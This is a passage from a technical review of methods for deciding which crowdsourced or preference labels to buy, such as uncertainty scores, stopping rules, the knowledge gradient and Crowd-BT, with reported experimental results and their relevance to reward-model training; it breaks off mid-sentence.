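Vote counts treat every item separately. A model trained on all the labels can also use what annotators said about similar items. Ipeirotis and colleagues trained a random forest of ten decision trees and averaged the trees' probabilities for A. With m as that average, the score is

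model uncertainty = 0.5 − |m − 0.5|

It ignores the item's own vote count, so it may direct labels to an item that a dozen annotators have already settled. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two uncertainties:

combined score = √(label uncertainty × model uncertainty)

A 2–1 vote on an item where the forest gives A a probability of 0.5 scores √(0.3125 × 0.5) = 0.40. If the forest gives A a probability of 0.9, the score falls to 0.18. Either a clear vote or a confident forest prediction is enough to lower an item's rank. The geometric mean worked best of the ways the researchers tried to combine the scores.

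They compared the scores on the eight datasets described earlier, at p = 0.6. Every item started with three labels, and they then bought two more at a time for the items each policy ranked highest. They measured the resulting classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over the whole course of buying and over the eight datasets.

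| How the buyer chose items | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | 0.770 |
| Label uncertainty | 0.789 |
| Label uncertainty, class-corrected | 0.789 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.809 |
| Label and model uncertainty | 0.823 |
| Label and model uncertainty, class-corrected | 0.825 |

The combined score beat label uncertainty alone on all eight datasets. Its lead over round-robin ranged from 0.012 on a tic-tac-toe dataset to 0.127 on a medical one. Model uncertainty alone was less reliable and did worse than round-robin on tic-tac-toe. Picking items with probability proportional to their scores did worse than always taking the top items, because so many labels went to the many items that were only slightly uncertain.

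Model uncertainty was much better at directing repeats when the model had trained on the noisy labels of the items it scored. This was unexpected because the 2008 paper had implied that model uncertainty helped as it does in active learning, where it finds unlabeled items that are hard to classify. Ipeirotis and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing three forests on the mushroom data. The best one trained on all the noisy labels, including those of the items it then scored. Another used cross-validation, so it never saw an item's label before scoring it. The third trained on the correct labels.

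If a random forest was not trained on an item's label, its uncertainty can show only that the item is hard, because it is the same whether the label is right or wrong. If the forest was trained on the label, its uncertainty tends to be higher when the label is wrong, because each tree normally trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the items. The trees trained on a wrong label tend to reproduce the error, while the others follow the item's correctly labeled neighbors. For example, if six trees predict A and four predict B, the uncertainty is about 0.4. If the label is right, all ten trees tend to agree and the uncertainty is close to zero. The forest trained on correct labels had the further disadvantage that new labels never changed it, so it kept choosing the same few items.

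These results are old and come from small tabular datasets, with errors that fall on items at random. Also, p = 0.6 is low. At p = 0.8, the combined score still produced the cleanest labels, but model uncertainty alone no longer beat round-robin. For preference labels, p seems likely to be between 0.7 and 0.9, so the gain over round-robin is probably smaller than in the table.

### Newer tests on images and text

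The geometric mean has a blind spot. If three annotators chose A and the model is 95% sure of B, both uncertainties are low, so the item ranks near the bottom, although such a conflict is a good reason to check the label. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, use a score that puts such items first:

score = cross-entropy between the votes and the model's prediction − entropy of the prediction

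The first term is large when the votes are surprising given the prediction. The second term lowers the priority of ambiguous items, which need many votes to settle. The table shows both scores for four items, using natural logarithms for the new one.

| Votes, A–B | Model's probability of A | Geometric mean | Cross-entropy minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2–1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
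| 3–0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 3–0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.80 |

A score that measures conflict between predictions and labels needs a model that has not memorized the labels, because a model that has will simply reproduce them. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) therefore requires predictions from cross-validation, the setup that did badly in the mushroom experiment. The findings are compatible because the newer scores compare the prediction with the label directly, while the label can affect the 2010 score only through training.

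Bernhardt and colleagues tested their method on photographs with about 51 human labels each and on 26,684 chest X-rays. For the photographs, they drew each new label from the actual distribution of human answers. For the X-rays, they drew it from an approximation based on radiologists' confidence. About 15% of the photographs and 13% of the X-rays started with a wrong label. To get 90% of labels right, random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as their method on the photographs and 3 times as many on the X-rays. The entropy term mattered less on the X-rays, so the researchers dropped it there. They suspect this is because the X-ray task has only two possible answers. If so, the term may also matter little for preference comparisons.

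Finding more errors did not always produce a better classifier. With 30% of the labels initially wrong, relabeling a third of the photographs raised accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%. Choosing photographs by a standard active-learning score corrected far fewer labels with the same budget but raised accuracy to 68.3%, perhaps because the chosen photographs were close to the boundary between classes, where a wrong label harms the classifier more. Pretraining on unlabeled images also reduced how much relabeling could help. A pretrained classifier reached 78.7% with the noisy labels and 80.7% with clean ones.

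Scores like these also help clean test sets. On a validation set with 40% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% appeared slightly better than one with 69.9%. After Bernhardt and colleagues relabeled the top-ranked 10% of the set, the two models scored equally, and after they relabeled 20%, the better model scored higher. They advise against ranking test items with a model under evaluation.

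*ActiveLab* scores each item with a weighted average of the model's probability for the current consensus, a similar probability for each annotator's vote, and the constant one over the number of classes. The item with the lowest score gets the next label. Suppose there are two possible answers, all weights are equal, and a typical annotator agrees with the consensus 80% of the time. An item with one vote for A scores 0.73 if the model is 90% sure of A and 0.53 if it is 90% sure of B. An unlabeled item on which the model is 90% sure scores 0.70. The buyer therefore starts with the item where the model and the vote disagree, then labels the unlabeled item, and leaves the item where they agree until last.

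In tests with real human labels on photographs, this score produced more accurate classifiers than random choice, standard active learning or the score of Bernhardt and colleagues. Goh and Mueller designed it to give lower priority to items on which many annotators have already disagreed. This works with ten classes, but with two classes and equal weights, a 2–1 vote and a 600–400 vote both score 0.56 if the model is undecided. Anyone using the score for preference comparisons should therefore limit the number of labels per item.

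*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, 2026) sets such a limit at three relabels per item. Its score first favors items close to the classifier's decision boundary, then gradually shifts towards items whose labels conflict with those of similar images. Al Forhad and Shi spent part of a fixed budget on relabeling and the rest on new images. With 30% of labels wrong, they reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 91% for *ActiveLab* and 88% for random relabeling. On small color photographs, they reached 47%, against 43% for random relabeling. When the errors followed a pattern, such as mistaking 7 for 1, *ActiveLab* was ahead for part of the run but finished about one point behind. With only 10% of labels wrong, the choice of score made little difference.

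The same simulated annotator supplied the repeat labels, with an independent chance of error each time. A real annotator who misunderstands an item may well make the same mistake again, so repeat labels should come from a different annotator.

There is less evidence on text, beyond the small gains Chen and colleagues reported. Other researchers working on text question whether disagreement is error at all. *ACTOR* (2023) trains a classifier with a separate output for each annotator, so it can learn different answers to the same item, and reports an advantage over active learning with a single output.

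### When people really differ

The Beta-tail score fixes the 600–400 problem only where annotators mostly agree in the long run. If 55% of people prefer response A to response B, the score typically takes roughly 270 votes to drop to 0.05, compared with about eight if 80% prefer A. A buyer who always relabels the most uncertain comparison will therefore spend heavily on questions of taste, and will learn only that a slight majority prefers one response, which hardly matters for training.

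Such comparisons are common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. A small gap between an ordinary reward model's scores for the two responses did not help to identify these comparisons, with an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better, but their best AUC was 0.65. A buyer can't rely on either kind of model to decide which comparisons not to relabel.

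The annotators' own answers may be more useful if they include how strongly each person prefers a response. If two people disagree and both say "much better", they probably want different things, and a third label won't reconcile them. If both say "slightly better", the responses are probably close, and choosing the wrong one matters little. A third label seems most worthwhile when one preference is strong and the other is weak, because a mistake is more plausible then. Nobody appears to have tested this rule.

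After buying the labels, the developer can train on the majority's choice or on the vote shares, known as soft labels. With a 4–1 vote, a soft label of 0.8 draws the Bradley-Terry gap towards ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, while a majority label keeps widening it. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that soft labels helped in classification when they spread noisy labels evenly. When they chose the repeats selectively, soft labels made little difference on one dataset, helped slightly on another and clearly hurt results on a third.

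The evidence on reward models is also mixed. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on datasets with split votes. With HelpSteer3, soft labels gave 79.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark and majority labels gave 77.7%. With MultiPref, majority labels did better on RewardBench (75.9% to 71.7%), but soft labels did better on a second benchmark, PPE-P (59.3% to 57.1%). Soft labels usually gave better calibrated probabilities. They also worked better when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model, because the reward model trained on majority labels soon began to give high scores to responses that a stronger reward model scored poorly.

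A soft label still leaves an ambiguity. A 60–40 vote could mean that everyone finds the responses nearly equal, or that two groups have strong and opposite tastes, and a Bradley-Terry model represents both with the same small gap. Fang and colleagues instead give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer response 1 is then

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

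where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine both quantities, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. More votes don't help, however many the buyer collects.

The solution is to ask instead whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, say at −1 and 1. If a response clears the low bar with probability 84% and the high one with probability 16%, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. These "anchor" labels fix the scale, and the model learns to predict the mean and standard deviation from the text.

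With anchors from a language-model judge, the MultiPref model's accuracy rose to 80.4% on RewardBench, but on PPE-P it was 58.2%, below the plain soft-label model's 59.3%. All the anchors in the experiments came from language models or an existing reward model, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge and not from modeling disagreement. Subtracting a penalty for high variance did, however, lead to better choices when the researchers picked the best of several responses. A buyer may therefore learn more about a divided comparison from a few ratings of single responses than from another round of votes.

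### When to stop

A score decides which item to label next, and a stopping rule decides when to stop labeling an item. The simplest stopping rule is to buy two labels and add a third only if they disagree. Other rules continue until one answer has three votes, or until one answer leads by two. The table assumes independent annotators with p = 0.7 on every item. The last column instead shows the cost on a comparison where people are evenly divided.

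| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average labels | Average labels on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three labels | 0.784 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Two labels, third on disagreement | 0.784 | 2.42 | 2.50 |
| First to lead by two, at most five labels | 0.819 | 3.02 | 3.25 |
| First to three votes | 0.837 | 3.89 | 4.13 |
| First to lead by two, no limit | 0.845 | 3.45 | 4.00 |

Collecting labels for each item until one answer leads by two, with a limit of five labels, costs almost the same as buying three labels for every item and is 3.5 points more accurate. Without the limit, it is more accurate than the first-to-three rule and costs less.

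The lead works well because it contains all the evidence in the votes when all annotators have the same accuracy p. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in favor of A by p / (1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by the same factor. At p = 0.7, a lead of two means odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1. Stopping at preset odds is called a sequential probability ratio test. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends the test to annotators of differing reliability, with a rule for choosing whom to ask next and a maximum number of labels.

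Real items vary in difficulty, which makes a fixed lead less reliable. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, analyzed 250,000 answers from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform and found items spread almost evenly from easy to very hard. They propose stopping after t votes if the gap between the two answers is at least

C√t − εt

The first term allows for chance, since the gap between two equally popular answers typically grows in proportion to √t. A larger C improves accuracy but requires more labels. The second term ends labeling on items where the vote stays close. With C = 1.5 and ε = 0.25, a vote of 2–0 or 3–1 is enough to stop. The required gap never goes much above two, and it reaches zero at 36 votes, so no item can receive more than 36. With ε = 0, an item would still need a gap of nine after 36 votes.

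In simulations based on the Microsoft data, giving up with ε between 0.2 and 0.3 produced fewer errors for the same money than ε = 0. On a set of 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the rule needed about 6 labels per question to match the error rate of a majority vote over all 10. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) shows why close items need so many votes. For the stopping rule it analyzes, the bound on the expected number of votes grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in popularity, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the bound.

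For preference data, these rules make most sense after a first pass of single labels. The developer can rank the comparisons by how strongly a cross-validated reward model's prediction contradicts the label, buy a second label for the top-ranked ones, and add a third where the two labels differ. A limit of three to five labels per comparison keeps those that divide annotators from using up the budget. If a comparison reaches the limit without a clear lead, the developer can use its vote share as a soft label.

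Early stopping slightly distorts those shares. If 60% of people prefer A, a rule that collects two labels, and a third if they disagree, gives A an average share of 61.6%, because it often stops at 2–0 and can never record a tie. Training on each vote separately removes this bias, since 60% of all votes still favor A on average, but it gives more weight to comparisons with more votes. Unlike these rules, the knowledge gradient calculates how much the next label is likely to improve the result.

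## Allocating labels one at a time with the knowledge gradient

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, work out the value of the next label by treating the whole purchase as one optimization problem. Given a fixed number of labels, the buyer must choose which item to label next so that as many aggregated labels as possible are correct when the budget runs out.

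### The decision problem

The buyer has K items, each a yes/no question, and can afford T labels. As in the Beta-tail score, an unknown share θ of all annotators would answer yes to an item, and the right answer is yes if θ is at least 0.5. For preference data, "yes" can mean "response A is better".

The buyer's belief about each θ is a Beta(a, b) distribution. It usually starts as the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Each yes label adds 1 to a, and each no label adds 1 to b. An item with two yes labels and one no label is in state (3, 2), and its next label will be yes with probability a / (a + b) = 3/5.

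Let I(a, b) be the probability that θ is at least 0.5. The buyer will finally choose the likelier answer, which is right with probability

h(a, b) = max( I(a, b), 1 − I(a, b) )

This is one minus the Beta-tail score. The reward, computed after the last label, is the sum of h over all items, which is the expected number of correct aggregated labels.

No policy is best for every possible set of θ values. Chen, Lin and Zhou show this with three items and one label left to buy. Item 1 has two yes votes, item 2 has one yes and one no, and item 3 has a single yes. The majority decides each item's answer, and a coin flip settles ties. One more label can't change the majority on item 1. On item 2, it would break the tie and raise the probability of a right answer by the distance between θ₂ and 0.5. On item 3, a "no" would create a tie, which helps if the existing vote is wrong and hurts if it is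 right.

Suppose θ₂ is 0.6. If θ₃ is 0.4, a label on item 3 adds 0.30 to expected accuracy and a label on item 2 adds only 0.10. If θ₃ is 0.8, a label on item 3 subtracts 0.10, so item 2 is the better choice. The buyer doesn't know θ₃ and can only pick the label that does best on average over the plausible values, which requires a prior.

Once there is a prior, a best policy exists. Dynamic programming finds it by working out the best final purchase for every possible set of vote counts, then the best purchase before that, and so on back to the start. This is infeasible at realistic sizes, because spreading 100 labels over 50 items can produce about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ different sets of vote counts.

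The knowledge gradient avoids this by looking only one label ahead. For an item in state (a, b),

expected gain = a/(a + b) · [h(a + 1, b) − h(a, b)] + b/(a + b) · [h(a, b + 1) − h(a, b)]

The buyer labels the item with the largest expected gain, updates its state and recalculates the expected gains. With one label left, this gives the same answer as dynamic programming.

### The one-step rule stalls

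The table shows the formula's results for the three items, starting from a uniform prior. The last row shows item 2 after another yes label.

| Item | Votes, yes–no | State | Gain if yes | Gain if no | Expected gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–0 | (3, 1) | 1/16 | −3/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1–1 | (2, 2) | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1–0 | (2, 1) | 1/8 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
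| 2, after a yes | 2–1 | (3, 2) | 1/8 | −3/16 | 0 | 1/8 |

For item 1, the current answer is right with probability 7/8. A yes label would raise this to 15/16, and a no label would lower it to 11/16. A yes has probability 3/4, so the expected gain is 3/4 · 1/16 − 1/4 · 3/16 = 0. Only item 2 has a positive gain, so the buyer labels it.

If the answer is yes, all three expected gains are now zero and the rule no longer distinguishes between the items. The same thing happens whenever every item has a leading answer. A single label can then extend a lead or reduce it, possibly to a tie, but it can't make the other answer the better choice, so the possible gains and losses average to zero.

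Chen, Lin and Zhou prove that this can make the policy inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited labels would not lead to the right answer on every item. If the buyer breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered item, each evenly balanced item gets one label, and then item 1 gets all the rest, however large the budget. Breaking ties at random removes that problem, but the buyer then chooses most items at random.

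The zeros are correct for one more label, but two labels together can be worth something. Item 3 has a single "yes". The probability that its next two labels are both "no" is 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6. In that case, the buyer would change the answer from yes to no, raising the probability of being right from 5/16 to 11/16. Two labels on item 3 are therefore worth 1/6 · 3/8 = 1/16 in expected accuracy, even though the first alone is worth nothing. Two labels on item 2, which stands at 2–1, are also worth 1/16. Two labels on item 1 are still worth nothing, since they can at most produce a tie.

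### The optimistic rule

Chen, Lin and Zhou's solution, the optimistic knowledge gradient, ranks items by the larger of the two possible gains and ignores the other. After the yes on item 2, the three scores are 1/16, 1/8 and 1/8, so items 2 and 3 tie for the next label and item 1 comes last. Looking two labels ahead gives the same order in this example.

Under a uniform prior, their formula reduces to a simple function of the votes. If the leading answer has y votes and the other has n, the optimistic score is

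C(y + n + 1, n) / 2^(y + n + 2)

| Votes | Beta-tail score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1–1 | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| 2–2 | 0.500 | 0.156 |
| 10–10 | 0.500 | 0.084 |
| 2–1 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| 1–0 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2–0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3–0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |

The two scores differ most on ties. The Beta-tail score stays at 0.5 however long a tie lasts, while the optimistic score falls as votes accumulate, because each additional vote adds less information. It falls so slowly that an item tied at 19–19 still ranks just above one on which the first two annotators agreed, so preference data would still need the earlier cap on labels per comparison.

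The optimistic score is always positive and approaches zero as an item collects labels. Any neglected item therefore eventually reaches the top of the list, so with an unlimited budget every item gets unlimited labels. Chen, Lin and Zhou use this to prove that the rule is consistent, meaning that its accuracy approaches 100% as T goes to infinity. This guarantee is weak, as they acknowledge, and labeling every item equally often would also satisfy it. A pessimistic rule, which ranks items by the smaller gain, is not consistent.

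Scoring K items before each of T label purchases takes time proportional to KT and memory proportional to K. The Gittins index, the main alternative in the experiments, accounts for labels further in the future but takes far more computation. For 8,000 labels on 800 items, the optimistic rule took 5.5 seconds and an approximate Gittins rule took 131 seconds.

### Annotators of unequal reliability

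So far every annotator has been interchangeable. To tell them apart, the model gives annotator j a reliability w, the probability of giving the same answer as a randomly chosen reliable annotator:

P(annotator j says yes) = wθ + (1 − w)(1 − θ)

Someone with w = 1 answers yes with probability θ, someone with w = 0.5 is guessing, and someone with w = 0 always reverses the answer. If θ = 0.8 and w = 0.9, the probability of a yes is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

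The buyer now chooses an item and an annotator together, and each label updates the beliefs about both. If an annotator answers yes on an item that most others have labeled yes, the estimate of the annotator's reliability w rises. An answer on an item that nobody has labeled gives no information about the annotator, because both answers were equally likely whatever w is. Labels from an annotator whose expected reliability is 0.5 similarly give no information about the item.

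After these joint updates, the beliefs are no longer Beta distributions. Chen, Lin and Zhou therefore replace the exact result after each label with separate Beta distributions for the item and the annotator, chosen to match its means and variances. The consistency proof doesn't cover this version. This version also requires the buyer to be able to assign a particular item to a particular person, which is possible with an in-house team but often not in an open marketplace.

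### Simulated and real labels

Chen, Lin and Zhou simulated how labels would be allocated among 21 items with θ evenly spaced from 0 to 1. With an average of five labels per item, the optimistic rule gave fewer labels to the hardest items (θ = 0.45 or 0.5) than to moderately hard ones (such as θ = 0.35 or 0.4). At an average of 15, the items at 0.45 and 0.55 got more labels than the item at 0.5, which received the most only at an average of 50. Leaving nearly hopeless items until last is sensible when the budget is small.

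They then compared policies on 50 simulated items, with budgets of 2 to 20 labels per item and five different distributions of difficulty. The optimistic rule was the most accurate in most settings. The class-corrected label uncertainty of Ipeirotis and colleagues matched it when most items were easy, and the Gittins rule matched it when most were hard. The plain knowledge gradient with random tie-breaking was barely better than choosing items at random. With 100 annotators of varying reliability, the optimistic rule beat every alternative they tried. This comparison did not include label uncertainty or the Gittins rule, which do not model individual annotators.

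The real data consisted of 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by ten of 164 crowdworkers. When the policies did not account for differences between annotators, the optimistic rule, the Gittins rule and corrected label uncertainty all did well, with the Gittins rule slightly ahead of the optimistic one. When the optimistic rule also modeled annotator reliability, it reached 92.05% accuracy with 40% of the labels, about four per question, and did much better than the version that did not.

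Much of the benefit on real data therefore seems to come from choosing which annotators to ask and judging how reliable they are. A buyer who can't identify or choose annotators has little reason to expect the optimistic rule to beat the simpler label-uncertainty score.

### When one label informs other pairs

The decision process treats each item separately, so it can't pool information across pairs that share a response, whereas a reward model does. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) objects to applying the earlier method to pairs for this reason. Ranking 100 responses would mean tracking 4,950 pairs as if they were unrelated.

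Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced for ranking documents, connects the pairs through Bradley-Terry scores. Let g = σ(r(A) − r(B)) be the usual Bradley-Terry probability. An annotator of quality η prefers A with probability

ηg + (1 − η)(1 − g)

This has the same form as the reliability model above, with g in place of θ. At a score gap of 2, g is 0.88, so an annotator with η = 0.9 prefers A with probability 0.80. The probability is 0.50 for an annotator who guesses and 0.12 for one who always reverses the answer.

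The buyer models each score with a normal distribution and each η with a Beta distribution. When a perfect annotator prefers A to B, the estimate of r(A) rises by the variance of r(A) times 1 − g. Surprising answers therefore change the scores most, as they do in reward-model training. A label from a known guesser doesn't change the scores, and a label from a known reverser moves them in the opposite direction.

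To choose the next label, the buyer considers every combination of two responses and an annotator, and calculates how far the answer is likely to shift the beliefs. The measure is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, with a weight γ on the part that concerns the annotator:

expected shift in the two scores + γ · expected shift in η

A larger γ means more labels are used to find out which annotators are reliable. In simulations with many unreliable annotators, γ = 0 improved the ranking quickly at first, but accuracy later fell because unreliable annotators kept receiving work. At γ = 30, the ranking improved slowly because too many early labels were used to test annotators. When nearly all annotators were reliable, γ = 0 or 1 worked best. Chen, Bennett and colleagues suggest γ = 5 for a small budget and γ = 10 for a large one, or starting high and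 halving γ as the budget runs down.

Another of their simulations is relevant to choosing between repeats and new pairs. It has 100 objects, 100 annotators with an average quality of 0.67, and 4,000 labels in total. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the final ranking orders correctly.

| How the 4,000 labels were spread | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 0.849 | 0.946 |
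| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 0.804 | 0.894 |
| 200 pairs, twenty labels each | 0.748 | 0.803 |

Both methods did better when the labels were spread over more pairs. Repeats weren't necessary to identify bad annotators either. The correlation between estimated and true annotator quality was 0.95 with one label per pair, because the shared scores let the model compare each annotator with the others. This agrees with what Khetan and colleagues found for classifiers. However, the simulated annotators made as many mistakes on obvious pairs as on close ones, which is unrealistic for preferences.

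Crowd-BT can fail badly if most annotators are unreliable. When the annotators' average quality was 0.33, it ordered only 11% of pairs correctly if it initially assumed that everyone was perfect. Starting instead from each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

### Crowd-BT on real comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known reading levels from 1 to 12. They showed 624 annotators passages from two documents at a time and asked which was harder to read, collecting 12,728 labels. With all the labels, Crowd-BT ordered up to 69.8% of pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry up to 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry did worst, at 67.0%.

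Choosing which labels to use made a larger difference. The best accuracy in this test was 68.4%, and the table shows how many labels each policy needed to reach a given fraction of it.

| Fraction of best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

The paper's headline result is 90% of the best accuracy with about 3% of the labels. That is an accuracy of 61.6%. A random ranking would already get half the pairs right, so this is only 63% of the best accuracy's improvement over chance. The result for 98% of the best accuracy is more useful to someone buying labels, since γ = 5 reached it with about a fifth as many labels as random selection.

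A single quality score can't describe an annotator who makes systematic errors. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) points out that Crowd-BT can't extract any information from biased answers. For example, it would rate someone who always picks the response on the left as a guesser. An annotator who favors long responses may be accurate when the two lengths match, but Crowd-BT can't use only those labels. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) keeps Crowd-BT's basic idea and improves the statistics by combining Bradley-Terry scores and annotator quality in a Bayesian model that is quick to fit.

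### Knowledge gradients for rankings

Crowd-BT chooses labels that should shift the buyer's beliefs, whether or not the shift improves the ranking. Chen, Jiao and Lin criticize this as a heuristic with no clear objective. They apply the knowledge gradient to Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Their buyer picks the pair and annotator with the largest expected improvement in tau. Even finding the best ranking for a given set of beliefs is intractable in general, so they approximate the beliefs in a form where sorting items by estimated score gives the best ranking.

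A better objective doesn't guarantee better choices. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulated teachers comparing pieces of student work, with 5 to 25 pieces and 5 to 30 comparisons per piece. It tested three knowledge-gradient rules. The first favored the comparison likely to change the current ranking most, the second favored the one that would most reduce uncertainty about each piece's rank, and the third favored the one that would best separate the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty. A simpler rule chose the pair whose result was hardest to predict.

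The simple rule gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. The knowledge-gradient rule that separates scores did better only at the highest noise level. With ten pieces and 100 comparisons, it left 7% of pairs in the wrong order, against 9% for the simple rule. The rule that minimized rank uncertainty was the weakest of the adaptive rules at moderate noise. Jayasinghe and colleagues suspect that looking one step ahead makes this rule exploit current estimates too much.

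With 15 pieces and 450 comparisons, the simple greedy rule also tried only 49% of the possible pairs. Making a fifth of the choices random raised this to 72% but did not make the ranking more accurate. Many direct comparisons seem unnecessary when the scores already link the pieces through other pieces.

The simulated rankings also tolerated some careless answers. At moderate noise, the median error was 4.4% whether none or 30% of the answers were replaced with coin flips. Buying fewer judgments would save as much money as replacing some paid judgments with random answers, an option Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest, and would add no noise.

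### Swiss tournaments

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* adapts the Swiss tournament from chess, which pairs players with similar scores in each round, so strong players soon stop meeting weak ones. Its variant, Swiss InfoGain, scores each possible pair of responses as p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of the probability that the first response wins. The score is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 if one response has a 90% chance of winning. After each round, the winners' ratings go up and the losers' go down, with larger changes for surprising results.

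Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with known quality and allowed ties, which were most likely between items of similar quality. They measured the correlation between estimated and true quality for budgets of 500 to 20,000 comparisons, averaged over 100 runs. One alternative was Borda-Copeland, which compares every item with every other (4,950 pairs) and counts wins. The standard baseline was a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs.

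Swiss InfoGain did best over most of the range. Borda-Copeland needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake it, and random pairs with Bradley-Terry needed more than 17,500. Borda-Copeland was the most accurate at the largest budgets, and Bradley-Terry caught up with it at about 20,000 comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain used, giving about 550 in one experiment and an average of just under 2,500 in the other. The claimed savings of 83% and 86% match the higher figure.

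The baseline may also be weaker than it should be, because its Bradley-Terry fit stops after 20 small gradient steps. With few comparisons, this leaves the scores well short of their best values, so some of the baseline's disadvantage at small budgets may come from unfinished training rather than random pairing. The experiment used no human labels and trained no reward model.

All these ranking methods need a pool of responses that annotators can compare with one another, which datasets with two responses per prompt don't provide. Annotators could connect such pairs by judging whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. It also proves, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, that cross-prompt pairs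 give more accurate labels because they tend to differ more in quality. However, annotators would have to read two prompts per label, which probably makes each label more expensive.

### Batches, priors and the wrong objective

In these methods, each answer arrives before the buyer chooses the next question. In practice, annotators work in parallel and buyers order labels in batches, which loses the saving from buying a third label only when the first two disagree. For the item with a single yes vote, ordering the other two labels together uses 2 labels, while buying them one at a time uses 1⅓ on average. Buyers can keep most of this saving by ordering in a few rounds, with at most one label per item in each round.

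With ranking methods, a batch can also contain overlapping questions. If one response's score is very uncertain, many pairs that include it will rank highly, even though the first few answers may settle its position. An ordinary Swiss tournament avoids this by using each item only once per round.

Annotators may not be available when the policy selects them. In the test with 800 questions, the optimistic rule's accuracy fell slightly after the first 40% of the labels. Chen, Lin and Zhou attribute this to the fixed dataset, which increasingly lacked the question-annotator pairs that the policy would have chosen.

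A wrong prior usually did little harm in their simulations. The exception was a set where about 94% of the right answers were yes. A uniform prior then needed 16 labels per item to match the accuracy of the correct prior. Randomizing the order of the responses removes this imbalance from preference data, but the buyer still has to guess how often people disagree. A uniform prior implies that two annotators agree on two thirds of items, which is close to several of the agreement rates reported earlier. If a pilot finds an agreement rate A, a symmetric Beta(c, c) prior fits it when

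c = (1 − A) / (2A − 1)

At 63% agreement c is 1.4, and at 80% it is 0.33.

The objective is a more serious problem for anyone training a reward model. Expected label accuracy counts finding the majority answer on a 51–49 comparison as much as on a 90–10 one, although the first barely matters for the reward model. The best policy can change with the objective even within a single experiment. At the highest noise level, Jayasinghe and colleagues' score-separating rule gave the better ranking, but the simple rule gave a better estimate of how uncertain each rank was. Training a reward model requires the sizes of the gaps between responses as well as their order.

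Label accuracy also doesn't measure what a model could learn from a new comparison. The optimistic rule gives unlabeled items the highest score, 0.25, so a buyer with a uniform prior labels every item once before repeating any. If the pool of comparisons is larger than the budget, this amounts to single labeling. That matches the earlier advice for cheap comparisons, but only because a first label improves the expected accuracy of its item more than a repeat label does.

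Chen, Lin and Zhou describe an extension that is closer to training a model. It predicts θ from an item's features with logistic regression, so each label also changes the predictions for similar items. None of the experiments described here used it. Its reward is still the accuracy of the labels on the K items in the pool, whereas a policy for reward models would have to estimate how much each label improves predictions on comparisons outside the pool.

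## Bandit rules and the savings that adaptivity can bring

Adaptive labeling is worthwhile only if it saves money compared with buying the same number of labels for every item. The possible savings depend largely on how much the items differ in difficulty.

### When all items are equally hard

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied a crowd in which each annotator j has the same accuracy p_j on every item. Annotators arrive one at a time and label a batch of items, and the buyer never gets the same person again. The quality of the crowd is

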